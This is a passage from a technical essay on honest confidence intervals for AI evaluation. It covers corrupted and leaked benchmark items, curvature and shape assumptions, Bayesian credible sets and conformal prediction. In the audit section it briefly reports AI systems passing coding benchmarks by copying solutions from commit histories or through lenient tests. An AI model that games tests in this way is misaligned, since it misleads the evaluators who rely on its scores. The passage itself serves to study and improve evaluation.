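Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. One of them, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026), studies a list of $d$ means, which could stand for $d$ separate abilities. When the contamination share is unknown, the best confidence set has a diameter of order $1/\sqrt{\log(n/d)} + 1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, much like the best width for one mean. Small sets are also hard to compute. For a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages, a diameter of $1/\sqrt k$ requires either exponentially many steps or a sample size of order $d$ to a power proportional to $k$, so halving the diameter multiplies that power by four.

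Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, consider a milder kind of corruption. Some of the measured objects are the wrong ones, but every measurement has the same normal noise, and the corruption can't respond to it. The best interval for an unknown share then has length of order

$$n^{-1/4}+\frac{\varepsilon^{1/2}}{\sqrt{\max(1,\ \log(e\,n\,\varepsilon^2))}}$$

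in units of the noise's standard deviation. With clean data, halving the interval takes 16 times as many observations, which is far better than the logarithmic rate under Huber's model. If the noise level is also unknown, the length can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes at least 256 times as many.

This model fits a test suite that contains some unsuitable tasks but scores all of them in the same reliable way, not one with a broken scoring program. The analyst has to choose between the two models beforehand, because Wang and colleagues prove that an interval that is honest under Huber's model can't also achieve the shorter length when the corruption is mild. The milder model also doesn't help with single pass-or-fail results, since an item that always passes is an ordinary Bernoulli item with a success rate of 1.

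When the estimand is a comparison, not knowing the corrupted share may lengthen the confidence interval by no more than a constant factor. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) shows this for a single regression coefficient. The result requires the corruption to be unrelated to the features, so that it doesn't distort differences between them. An analyst studying how scores fall with task length would have to believe that short tasks are no more likely than long ones to have leaked.

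### How much of a benchmark is corrupted?

The best-documented cases are in coding. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that experts had screened for defects, and Epoch AI was once confident that only 5% to 10% of them were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's systems had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Those flawed problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 problems may contain more. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

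OpenAI also looked for leakage by having one AI system question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that leakage occurred, but not what share of the problems leaked.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Yet the best systems pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points, so these systems must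 pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, so corruption can raise scores as well as lower them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some systems copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

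Expert-level questions are also hard to write without errors. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, with repeated attempts by AI systems as a cross-check. They confirmed 668 items without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Average scores rose by 7 to 10 points on the corrected version, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If those items account for the entire gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the benchmark.

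The share of errors varies widely across other benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language AI system, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU contain errors, and notes that the makers of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks. For ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of labels are wrong based on human labels, and 37% to 58% based on AI judges. The five most accurate systems make 42% to 48% of their errors on images with suspect labels. Risk evaluations have similar defects. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined 24 benchmarks of alignment failures and found that eight have defects that change the recorded outcome. One sycophancy test, for example, records whether the answer is correct instead of whether it is sycophantic.

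Leakage may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for these items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. This scoring assumes that the system could not have solved any of them by itself. In the 70% example, with a tenth of the items leaked and passed, giving no credit for those items produces a score of 60%, while leaving them out produces 67%.

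### From an audit to an interval

Most of these figures are unsuitable as upper bounds, because the reviewers looked where they expected to find defects. OpenAI's reviewers started from problems that a system failed or that a filter flagged. Reviewers who start there can easily miss items that a system passes because of a leak or a lenient test. An analyst who wants an upper bound should have people review a random sample of items, including those the system passed.

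Suppose reviewers check 100 random items and find 4 defective. The 97.5% upper confidence limit on the share of defective items is then 9.9%, which can serve as $\lambda$. Suppose also that the system passes 70% of 228 independent tasks. A 97.5% interval for the pass rate runs from 63.2% to 76.8%. Putting its ends into Horowitz and Manski's formulas gives an interval for the true rate that fails at most 5% of the time, since each of the two steps fails at most 2.5% of the time:

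$$\left[\frac{0.632-0.099}{0.901},\ \frac{0.768}{0.901}\right] = [59\%,\ 85\%]$$

The ordinary 95% interval would be 64–76%. If corruption may depend on the item, the interval becomes 53–87%. Using a hundred times as many tasks with the same audit would narrow the 59–85% interval only to 66–78%.

Reviewers also miss defects. If they find 80% of them, $\lambda$ has to rise from 9.9% to 12.4%. Automatic checks can be far less reliable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, compared a standard error-detection program with human review. The program estimated that 2% to 6% of labels were wrong, but reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. The program had been trained on the same faulty labels it was checking. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for items that stronger AI systems are more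 likely than weaker ones to get wrong. Of the items this method flags, 81% are mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The method finds bad items well, but the bound still has to account for the 3% of unflagged items that are bad.

An audit can also shorten the interval by establishing that every defect makes the system fail. The pass rate then becomes the lower limit, and the range for a 70% score and a 10% bound shrinks to 70–78%. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes extensions of Horowitz and Manski's bounds to partly verified data. Reviewing every item and repairing the defective ones is better still, because $\lambda$ then has to cover only the defects that reviewers missed. This can take a lot of work, however. The human review of RVL-CDIP took seven people about two years.

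Leakage is harder to bound, because a system that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it. Comparing scores on public and private tasks, as analysts have done for time horizons, gives some evidence of leakage. Tasks that no developer has seen avoid the problem, at least until developers have tuned several systems against them.

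## Which extra assumptions make shorter honest intervals possible?

An audit can limit how many test results are corrupted, but not how sharply a success curve bends. An interval that allows for every possible bend stays long even when the true curve is smooth. The analyst can shorten it only by ruling out some curves on other grounds or by accepting a weaker guarantee than coverage at every task length.

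We return to the example of the success rate on two-hour tasks, with 228 independent tasks spread evenly over 16 doublings of length. We treat each result as having a variance of 0.25.

### A stated bound on curvature

The most direct assumption is a limit $M$ on the curve's second derivative. For a success curve, $M$ is the most that the slope, in percentage points per doubling, can change over one further doubling. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, turn such a limit into a bias-aware interval. With a plain average as the estimate, the steps are:

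1. The analyst averages the results within $h$ doublings of two hours. The standard error is $50/\sqrt{28.5\,h}$ percentage points.
2. They work out the largest bias that any curve within the limit could cause, which is $Mh^2/6$.
3. They divide this bias by the standard error to get a ratio $t$, and replace the usual 1.96 with the multiplier $c(t)$ that solves

$$P\left(|Z+t|\le c(t)\right)=0.95$$

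where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution.

| Largest bias, in standard errors | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 1.960 | 2.181 | 2.646 | 3.145 | 3.645 |

Adding the largest bias to the usual 1.96 standard errors would also give an honest interval, but it would be longer than necessary because the estimate can't be biased upwards and downwards at once. When the ratio $t$ of the largest bias to the standard error is 0.5, the multiplier would be 2.46 instead of 2.18. When the bias is large, nearly all the misses fall on one side, and the shorter interval's multiplier approaches $t+1.645$.

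With a curvature limit, the window that minimizes the worst-case mean squared error has a largest bias of half a standard error, so analysts would normally need a multiplier of 2.18. For $M=2$, this window extends 2.9 doublings on either side. The standard error is 5.5 points, the largest bias is 2.8 points, and the interval is plus or minus 12 points. With a multiplier of 1.96 instead, coverage could be as low as 92%, or 72% if the window were also 50% wider. Armstrong and Kolesár show that no other honest method can give much shorter intervals for the same $M$.

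They recommend reporting results for a range of plausible values of $M$:

| $M$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, in doublings either side | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% interval, in points | ±10.7 | ±12.0 | ±13.8 | ±15.9 | ±18.3 |

At $M=1$ the window stops at the longest tasks in the suite. Elsewhere the interval's length grows like $M^{1/5}$, so doubling $M$ lengthens it by about 15%. If the estimate is 50% and the safety threshold is 65%, the interval stays below the threshold for any $M$ up to about 6.

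The estimate usually changes too, because a larger $M$ requires a narrower window. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalyse a study of Head Start, a US programme for poor children. The study compared child mortality in counties just above and just below a cut-off for help with applying. With $M=0.0014$, the estimated effect is −1.1 deaths per 100,000, with an interval from −2.2 to −0.01. With $M=0.299$, the estimate is −3.2, with an interval from −6.4 to 0.01.

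The data can rule out a value of $M$ by showing a sharper bend than it allows, but they can't confirm one, since a bend may be too narrow to see. The analyst has to choose $M$ from knowledge of the subject. METR's logistic formula gives some guidance. If the curve's slope is 10 points per doubling at the 50% level, the slope changes by at most 1.5 points per doubling, so $M=2$ allows for it. With $\beta=1$, the slope changes by up to 4.6 points per doubling, and an analyst who chose $M=2$ would have excluded METR's own curve.

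Armstrong and Kolesár also offer a rule of thumb: fit a fourth-degree polynomial to all the data and use its largest second derivative as $M$. They conjecture that the resulting interval is honest if the true curve bends no more sharply near the point of interest than the polynomial does at its sharpest bend. The rule did reasonably well in their simulations, but when they instead set $M$ to a third of its correct value, coverage fell to 75% for one simulated curve and 78% for another.

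Choosing $M$ too large also makes the interval exclude wrong values less often, an effect that Freeman (2026) measures in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*. If the true rate is no further from a threshold than twice the largest bias $M$ allows, no honest test can be guaranteed to tell the two apart more often than its false alarm rate. Freeman calls this range the dead zone and recommends reporting its half-width next to the interval. For $M=2$ the half-width is 5.5 points, and the true rate has to be about 19 points from the threshold for a guaranteed 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both figures apply even if the actual bias is zero.

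With a curvature limit, the dead zone shrinks along with the standard error as tasks are added, but with corrupted results it doesn't. For example, if up to 5% of results may be wrong in either direction, the dead zone extends 10 points on either side of the threshold at every sample size.

### Success that never rises with task length

The analyst can assume something about the curve's shape without choosing a number, such as that longer tasks are never easier on average. Then, apart from noise, the average result on somewhat shorter tasks is at least the success rate at two hours, and the average on somewhat longer tasks is at most that rate. The interval runs from the average for longer tasks minus 1.96 standard errors to the average for shorter tasks plus 1.96 standard errors. Each end falls on the wrong side of the true success rate at most 2.5% of the time, however rough the curve is.

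*Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (Cai, Low and Xia, 2013) uses the data to choose the widest window for which the tasks just outside one end have a similar success rate to those just outside the other. The interval is computed without those outside tasks, so choosing the window this way keeps coverage at 95%, unlike the model choices that reduce coverage elsewhere.

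The gain depends on the true curve. If the curve is flat for 3.3 doublings on either side, a window of that size gives an interval 29 points long. If the curve falls by 10 points per doubling, the best window is 1.9 doublings on either side and the expected interval length is 57 points. That is longer than the 24 points for $M=2$, but the analyst has declared nothing about slope or curvature. As tasks accumulate, the interval shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for the flat curve and $n^{-1/3}$ for the falling one.

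Requiring that the curve never rise lets the interval adapt only to smoothness between 0 and 1, which means up to a limited slope. A falling curve doesn't get a shorter interval for being straight, because another curve could stay level for a short stretch and then rejoin it without ever rising, and the data would barely show the difference. The rougher side of the curve also determines the interval's length. In an example from Cai and Low, decreasing curves are smoother on one side of the point than on the other, and the interval shrinks at the rate for the less smooth side because it needs tasks from both sides.

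Convexity extends the range to smoothness between 1 and 2. A falling convex curve falls more and more slowly, so its average over a symmetric window overestimates the success rate at the centre. Halving the window at least halves the overestimate. If anything, then, the narrow average is too high, and twice the narrow average minus the wide average is too low. These two estimates give the ends of an interval that is 37 points long for any straight line, however steep, if the window extends 3.3 doublings either side. Cai and colleagues credit Dümbgen (2003) with bands for whole curves that adapt under either shape assumption, except near the ends of the range.

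These results describe how fast the intervals shrink, but the constants are much less impressive. Cai and colleagues prove that their 95% interval is at most 14.4 times as long as the shortest possible for each monotone curve and at most 24 times as long for each convex one.

### A flat stretch and a sudden drop

Neither shape is certain to hold for AI systems. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and a long routine job may be easier for an AI system than a short puzzle. The mix of tasks matters too. If most of a suite's eight-hour tasks come from a family that the system handles well, success will rise as tasks approach eight hours.

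The data can partly check the assumption that success never rises with task length. If success is much higher on longer tasks than on shorter ones, the lower end of the monotone interval lies above its upper end, and the interval is empty. The check misses small rises, but these do limited harm. If success on a longer task type never exceeds success on a shorter one by more than 3 points, widening the interval by 3 points at each end makes it honest again.

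Convexity is a poor assumption at the 50% horizon. As tasks get longer, a falling logistic curve is concave until success reaches 50% and convex after that. Convexity is more plausible for long tasks that the system rarely completes.

Three possible curves show what each assumption does at two hours. The first falls by 10 points each time task length doubles. The second falls at the same rate until it reaches 50% at two hours, then stays flat. The third is 70% for tasks up to two hours and 20% for longer ones. Each cell gives the coverage and expected length of a nominal 95% interval, with the window sizes used above.

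| Assumption | Steady fall | Flat after two hours | Sudden drop after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature at most 2 | 97%, 24 points | 81%, 24 points | 1%, 24 points |
| Never rises | over 99%, 57 points | 97%, 47 points | 98%, 88 points |
| Convex | 95%, 37 points | 97%, 41 points | 7%, 37 points |

The curvature interval fails at both corners because the slope changes abruptly there, which no finite $M$ allows. Its length is the same in all three cases, so readers can't detect the failure from the length. The monotone interval becomes very long at the drop, which is reasonable because success differs by 50 points between slightly shorter and slightly longer tasks. For a decision where a sudden loss or persistence of ability matters, the monotone interval seems the safest of the three, despite its length.

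### Roughness that looks alike at every scale

Under self-similarity, a curve that is rough at a fine scale must show some roughness at coarser scales too, where there are enough data to measure it. Giné and Nickl introduced the condition for confidence bands. Let $b_w$ be the largest bias, over all task lengths, of an average with window $w$. In the notation of Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, and leaving out constants, the condition is

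$$\varepsilon B\,w^{\gamma}\ \le\ b_w\ \le\ B\,w^{\gamma}$$

for every small enough window. Here $\gamma$ is the smoothness, $B$ limits the roughness, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the usual smoothness assumption. The lower limit is new, and it lets the analyst bound the bias of a narrow window $w_1$ from that of a wider window $w_2$:

$$b_{w_1}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{\gamma} b_{w_2}$$

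The analyst estimates the bias of the wide window by comparing fits with different windows, and widens the band by the resulting bound. With $\gamma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, halving the window at least halves the bound. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound for the narrow window is 2.5 times the bias of the wide one, so the analyst has to compare windows that differ much more in size.

The band then adapts to both $\gamma$ and $B$, but its width contains a factor of $\varepsilon^{-1/(2\gamma+1)}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 2.2 if $\gamma=1$ and 1.6 if $\gamma=2$. Armstrong proves that every adaptive band must be wider by a factor of this order, even when the true curve satisfies the condition with a much larger $\varepsilon$, and that $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from the data. The result is as good as knowing the smoothness class with $B/\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The analyst must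 still declare a number, but $\varepsilon$ is a ratio without units and may be easier to agree on than $B$.

*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) shows that a slightly weaker form of the condition is sufficient for adaptation over a continuous range of smoothness, and that relaxing it any further makes adaptation impossible. Separating smoothness classes, as Hoffmann and Nickl do, works only for finitely many levels. Bull also calls the excluded curves negligible, again because a random prior gives them probability zero. This is weak reassurance for AI evaluation, because such a prior produces curves that are rough at every scale and also gives METR's logistic curve probability zero.

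On a success curve, the corners of a flat stretch and a drop from 70% to 20% are visible at coarse scales, so the analyst would at least see signs of roughness. A curve that falls steadily except for one narrow dip is the dangerous case, because the coarse fit shows no sign of the dip.

A suite of 228 tasks also has few scales to compare. Halving a window four times shrinks it from 16 doublings to one, which holds about 14 tasks. Away from the ends of the suite, the difference between averages over four and two doublings on either side has a standard error of 4.7 points, while a curve with $M=2$ changes that difference by at most 4 points. Self-similarity may be useful with tens of thousands of tasks, but the roughness it relies on is hard to measure here.

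### Coverage at most task lengths

The analyst can avoid excluding curves by promising only that a band contains the true success rate at most task lengths. The analyst can build this band from the confidence set for the whole curve, which adapts over a twofold range of smoothness. If the root-mean-square error is at most $r$, the error exceeds $r/\sqrt q$ on at most a share $q$ of the range. With a radius $r$ of 11 points and $q = 1/4$, a band of plus or minus 22 points around the fitted curve therefore contains the true success rate over at least three quarters of the range. When the radius shrinks because the true curve is smooth, the band narrows too.

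This promise also comes closer to holding when an assumption is wrong. The earlier system, whose success rate falls to 31% at two hours and stays there until about 7.6 hours, violates $M=2$ because its curve has sharp corners. If the analyst still uses the interval of plus or minus 12 points at every task length, coverage averages about 93% over the suite, ignoring its ends, but is 45% at two hours.

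Average coverage is a sensible standard for a plot of the whole success curve, where readers want the general picture. When a decision depends on one task length, it has the same weakness as calibration, because the intervals miss most often where the curve bends most, and a threshold may lie there.

### One-sided bounds

A developer who wants to show that a system is below a capability threshold needs only an upper limit. With a curvature bound, the honest upper limit is the estimate plus the largest bias plus 1.645 standard errors. For an estimate of 50% and $M=2$, this limit is 61.8%, compared with 62.0% for the upper end of the two-sided interval. The difference is tiny because, in the worst case, most of the two-sided interval's misses already fall on one side.

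One-sided limits help much more when combined with a shape assumption, because the analyst can then ignore errors in the harmless direction. Suppose a system's success rate follows a logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes and a slope there of 10 percentage points per doubling of task length. Its true success rate at two hours is 19%. The curve is convex from 15 minutes to 16 hours, so averaging over that window can only bias the estimate for two hours upward. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the average therefore gives an honest upper limit without any allowance for bias, and this limit is about 28% on average.

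Monotonicity gives an upper limit on the success rate even for tasks longer than any in the suite. If a system solves 2 of 14 tasks between 10 and 20 hours, the 95% upper limit on its average success rate in that range is 39%. If longer tasks are never easier, the same limit holds for every task length above 20 hours. Monotonicity gives no corresponding lower limit. Cai and colleagues point out that an honest interval under such a shape assumption has to be unbounded on one side at the end of the range. For a success rate, this means that the interval reaches 0 or 1.

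A sudden drop in success doesn't invalidate a monotone upper limit. If success collapses before two hours, the shorter tasks make the limit too high, which is the safe direction. If it collapses just after two hours, the drop doesn't affect the limit, because the analyst has used only shorter tasks, where the system still succeeds. The limit does depend on the assumption that success doesn't recover at greater lengths.

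### Does a declared bound only move the subjectivity?

Genovese and Wasserman's complaint about arbitrary widths also applies to $M$, because an analyst who wants a short interval can choose a small $M$.

Armstrong and Kolesár reply that nobody avoids this choice. A common alternative is undersmoothing, which uses a window so narrow that the bias should be negligible and keeps the multiplier at 1.96. For two-hour tasks, a window of one doubling either side gives an interval of plus or minus 18.4 points without specifying $M$. But its coverage is at least 94% only if $M$ is below about 17, so the interval still depends on a curvature limit, which readers have to work out themselves. A bias-aware interval for that value of $M$ has about the same length and covers 95% of the time.

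The reply is partly convincing, but stating a value for $M$ doesn't justify it. A developer could also abuse the choice by picking $M$ after seeing which values keep the system below a threshold. Declaring $M$ before the test would prevent that. Bull suggests that analysts could set the constants for self-similarity by convention, as they do with the 95% level. A convention for $M$ would at least make intervals from different developers comparable, though it could still be wrong for a particular system. If the developer publishes the interval for several values of $M$, a reader who finds $M=2$ too optimistic can use the ±15.9 points for $M=8$ instead.

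## Do Bayesian methods and conformal prediction avoid these limits?

Many analysts prefer not to declare a bound such as $M$. Some put a prior distribution on the roughness of the success curve and update it with the data, but the resulting Bayesian interval has guaranteed coverage only on average over the prior. Others use conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage without assuming anything about the curve's shape, but its interval covers the next test result, which is usually a different quantity from the success rate. Both methods are still useful in AI evaluation.

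### A prior that learns roughness from the data

Suppose an analyst has a smooth success curve and, to keep the example simple, treats it as known. They divide the suite's 16 doublings of task length into eight windows of about 28 tasks each. In window $j$, they record the gap $D_j$ between the average result and the curve. Each gap has a standard error $s$ of 9.4 percentage points. If $\delta_j$ is the true departure from the curve, a hierarchical Bayesian model is

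$$D_j\sim N(\delta_j,\,s^2),\qquad \delta_j\sim N(0,\,\tau^2)$$

The second part is the prior, and $\tau$ is a complexity parameter. If $\tau$ is zero, the smooth curve is exactly right. In an empirical Bayes analysis, the analyst picks the $\tau$ that makes the observed gaps most probable. Here that means setting $\tau^2$ to the average of $D_j^2$ minus $s^2$, or to zero if that is negative. In a fully hierarchical analysis, the analyst also puts a prior on $\tau$ and averages over its plausible values.

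Given $\tau$, the updated distribution of $\delta_j$ is normal with mean $BD_j$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt B$, where $B=\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. The middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval. If we repeatedly drew a true curve from the prior and generated data from it, 95% of these intervals would contain the truth.

Suppose the true curve is smooth in seven windows but dips by two standard errors, or 19 points, in the window around two hours. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is then $s^2/2$ on average, which makes $B$ one third. With that value, the credible interval is plus or minus 10.6 points, compared with 18.4 from the window's own data. It contains the true success rate in the dip only 27% of the time, because the seven smooth windows keep the estimate of $\tau$ low and the estimate in the dip is therefore pulled too far towards the smooth curve. Coverage in the other seven windows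 is 99.9%, so average coverage is 91%.

A heavier-tailed prior, which assumes that most departures are tiny and a few are large, would handle a 40-point dip better. But a 19-point dip is too close to the noise to identify from the data alone, so the answer still depends heavily on the prior.

### Curves that credible sets miss

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, studied empirical Bayes for estimating a whole curve. They describe the curve by coefficients $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, where later coefficients describe finer detail. Under the prior, coefficient $i$ has variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a smoother curve. The analyst estimates $\alpha$ from the data and reports all curves within a certain root-mean-square distance of the estimated curve. If the analyst fixed $\alpha$ in advance,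 a prior rougher than the true curve would typically give good coverage, while a smoother one could give coverage of zero.

The estimate adapts well to unknown smoothness. But for some curves, the coverage of the credible set tends to zero along a sequence of increasing sample sizes, even if the analyst multiplies the radius by a fixed factor. These curves have long gaps in which every coefficient is zero, followed by coefficients of ordinary size. At any sample size, the data are informative only about the first several coefficients. If those end in a gap, the analyst will conclude that the curve is smoother than it is and report a credible set that is far too small. More data will reveal the coefficients after the gap, but a later gap can cause the same failure. In simulations with 20 to 5 million observations, at some sample sizes the estimate was far from the truth while the credible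 set was very narrow.

Let $S(a,b)$ be the sum of the squared coefficients from number $a$ to number $b$. Coverage returns if the analyst excludes curves that violate the polished tail condition:

$$\frac{S(N,\infty)}{S(N,\rho N)}\ \le\ L_0\quad\text{whenever } N \text{ is at least } N_0$$

With $\rho=2$, this means that the sum of the squared coefficients from $N$ onwards is at most $L_0$ times the sum between $N$ and $2N$. For declared values of the constants, the credible set is honest once the analyst enlarges it by a large enough factor, and its size stays close to the best possible. The condition is weaker than self-similarity, and it allows very smooth curves whose coefficients shrink exponentially, which self-similarity excludes.

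Szabó and colleagues give three reasons to think that the excluded curves are few:

- In a suitable mathematical sense of size, the curves that aren't self-similar form a negligible set.
- Excluding the troublesome curves makes estimation hardly any easier, so they aren't what makes the problem hard.
- Almost every curve drawn from one of the priors satisfies the condition for some $N_0$, so anyone who believes the prior has already accepted the condition.

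The third reason is the most relevant to a Bayesian, but it is of limited help with 228 tasks. For a curve with a smoothness of 1, the data are informative about roughly the first $228^{1/3}\approx 6$ coefficients. The condition would have to hold from about the sixth coefficient, but the result shows only that it holds eventually. A narrow dip also affects many coefficients, so allowing for such a dip requires a large $L_0$ and therefore a larger set.

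Credible intervals for sufficiently smooth summaries of the curve, such as its average over all task lengths, can avoid the problem and have correct coverage because their bias is negligible. Szabó and colleagues also report later work with a different empirical Bayes procedure that covers every curve in the class if the analyst specifies a minimum smoothness. The procedure adapts to smoothness levels from that minimum to twice the minimum, the same twofold range as before.

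### Averaging over candidate curves

Analysts who don't want to rely on one curve shape often average over several. In Bayesian model averaging, the combined distribution for the estimand is

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(\theta\mid\text{data})$$

where the weight $w_k$ is proportional to the prior probability of candidate $k$ times the probability of the data under that candidate. In stacking, the analyst instead chooses the weights whose combined predictions do best in cross-validation.

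Averaging the candidate models accounts for their disagreement, unlike picking a single one, but it can't account for an error they all share. Suppose three smooth curves put the success rate on two-hour tasks at 48%, 50% and 53%, each with a standard error of 4 points. Whatever the weights, the averaged 95% interval lies between 40% and 61%. If the true rate is 31% because of a dip that all three curves miss, the interval excludes it.

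More data may not help, because Bayesian weights usually concentrate on the candidate that predicts best, even when every candidate is wrong, and the interval then shrinks around that candidate's estimate. Stacking can give weight to several candidates, but a dip that covers three tasks barely changes the cross-validation errors that set the weights. The analyst could add a very flexible curve to the list, but would then need a prior on its roughness.

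### When average coverage is enough

A Bayesian can fairly object that an honest interval has to allow for the least favourable curve in the class even if nobody believes that curve is the true one. Suppose 2% of the plausible curves have a hidden dip. An interval that always misses for those curves and covers the others 95% of the time still has 93% coverage overall, and it can be much shorter than an honest one. A forecaster who publishes hundreds of estimates and wants them to be right on average has good reason to prefer it. A prior also lets the analyst treat a sharp bend as less likely than a mild one, whereas a curvature limit allows everything up to $M$ and nothing beyond it.

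Priors are particularly useful when a suite has many small groups of tasks. Suppose success rates across task families follow a beta distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and a system solves all four tasks in one family. Its raw success rate is 100%, but the Bayesian estimate is 64%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 86%. If the system had solved 40 out of 40, the estimate would be 90%. This partial pooling makes the estimates for small families less noisy. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents a model of this kind for benchmarks. But if the system's true success rate in that family is 100%, the interval from 39% to 86% is wrong.

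Several evaluation methods use similar models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, which models the nested structure of an evaluation directly, whereas Miller's clustered standard errors only adjust the variance to account for it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies a hierarchical model to benchmarks with related prompts. Analysts have also used priors to study capability trends and to bound rare failure rates.

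How much the prior matters depends on what is being estimated. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimates average performance on a given set of questions from repeated attempts, starting from either a uniform prior or earlier evidence. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also uses a fixed set of prompts, but chooses each next prompt based on the current uncertainty, which takes fewer samples than testing all prompts equally. In both cases, enough attempts will outweigh any reasonable prior. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds prediction intervals for untested AI systems from the results of others in the same family. Even unlimited attempts by the tested systems would not outweigh the prior here, because they can't show whether an untested system follows the same pattern.

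As with calibration, the argument is weakest for safety thresholds, because the decision concerns one system, which may not be typical of the population the 2% figure comes from. A credible interval can still inform the decision, but the analyst should show how the interval changes under a prior that makes sharp dips more likely.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no prior, and its guarantee doesn't depend on a correct statistical model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose an AI judge rates answers from 0 to 100, and an analyst wants to know what rating a human expert would give.

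1. The analyst settles on a prediction rule. Here, the prediction is simply the AI judge's rating.
2. They collect human ratings for 19 calibration answers that played no part in choosing the rule.
3. They compute the absolute difference between the two ratings for each answer and sort the differences. For 90% coverage they take the one in position $\lceil 0.9\times(19+1)\rceil=18$. Suppose it is 12 points.
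4. For a new answer that the AI judge rates at 70, they report an interval from 58 to 82.

The new answer's difference and the 19 calibration differences make 20, and the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. So it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. This works with only 19 calibration answers and even with a terrible judge, although a terrible judge will produce wide intervals.

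The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 20 answers is equally likely. Random draws from one pool are exchangeable. The 90% is also an average over answers, so coverage may be higher for easy answers and lower for hard ones, as with calibration.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies split conformal prediction to AI judges in this way, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends it to several judges at once. The method suits this purpose well because the analyst wants to know the next human rating.

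### The next result and the success rate

With pass-or-fail tasks, the next result is often the wrong thing to predict. If a system passes half of all two-hour tasks, a 95% prediction set for the next attempt usually has to contain both "pass" and "fail", which is correct but useless. The analyst wants an interval for the success rate, which could be narrow even though individual results are unpredictable.

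*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that such an interval can have guaranteed coverage with no assumptions about the curve. But when the task feature is continuous, so that no two tasks share exactly the same value, an interval with this guarantee cannot become arbitrarily short. It must also contain the next result, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

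Suppose a pool contains a billion tasks with slightly different lengths. In one scenario, the system has a 50% chance of passing each task. In another, someone has tossed a coin for each task beforehand, and the system always passes the tasks that came up heads and always fails the rest. An analyst who draws 228 tasks and tries each once sees the same kind of data in both scenarios. The analyst could tell them apart only by drawing the same task more than once, and the chance of that is about 1 in 40,000. In the coin-toss scenario, every task's true success rate is 0 or 1, and the analyst can't predict which. An interval that is valid in that scenario must therefore contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, even if the first scenario is true.

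Barber also calculated the minimum expected length. If every task has the same success rate $t$, with $t$ at most 50%, and the interval may miss with probability $\alpha$, the minimum is

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2t}\ \text{ if } t>\alpha,\qquad\qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } 0<t\le\alpha$$

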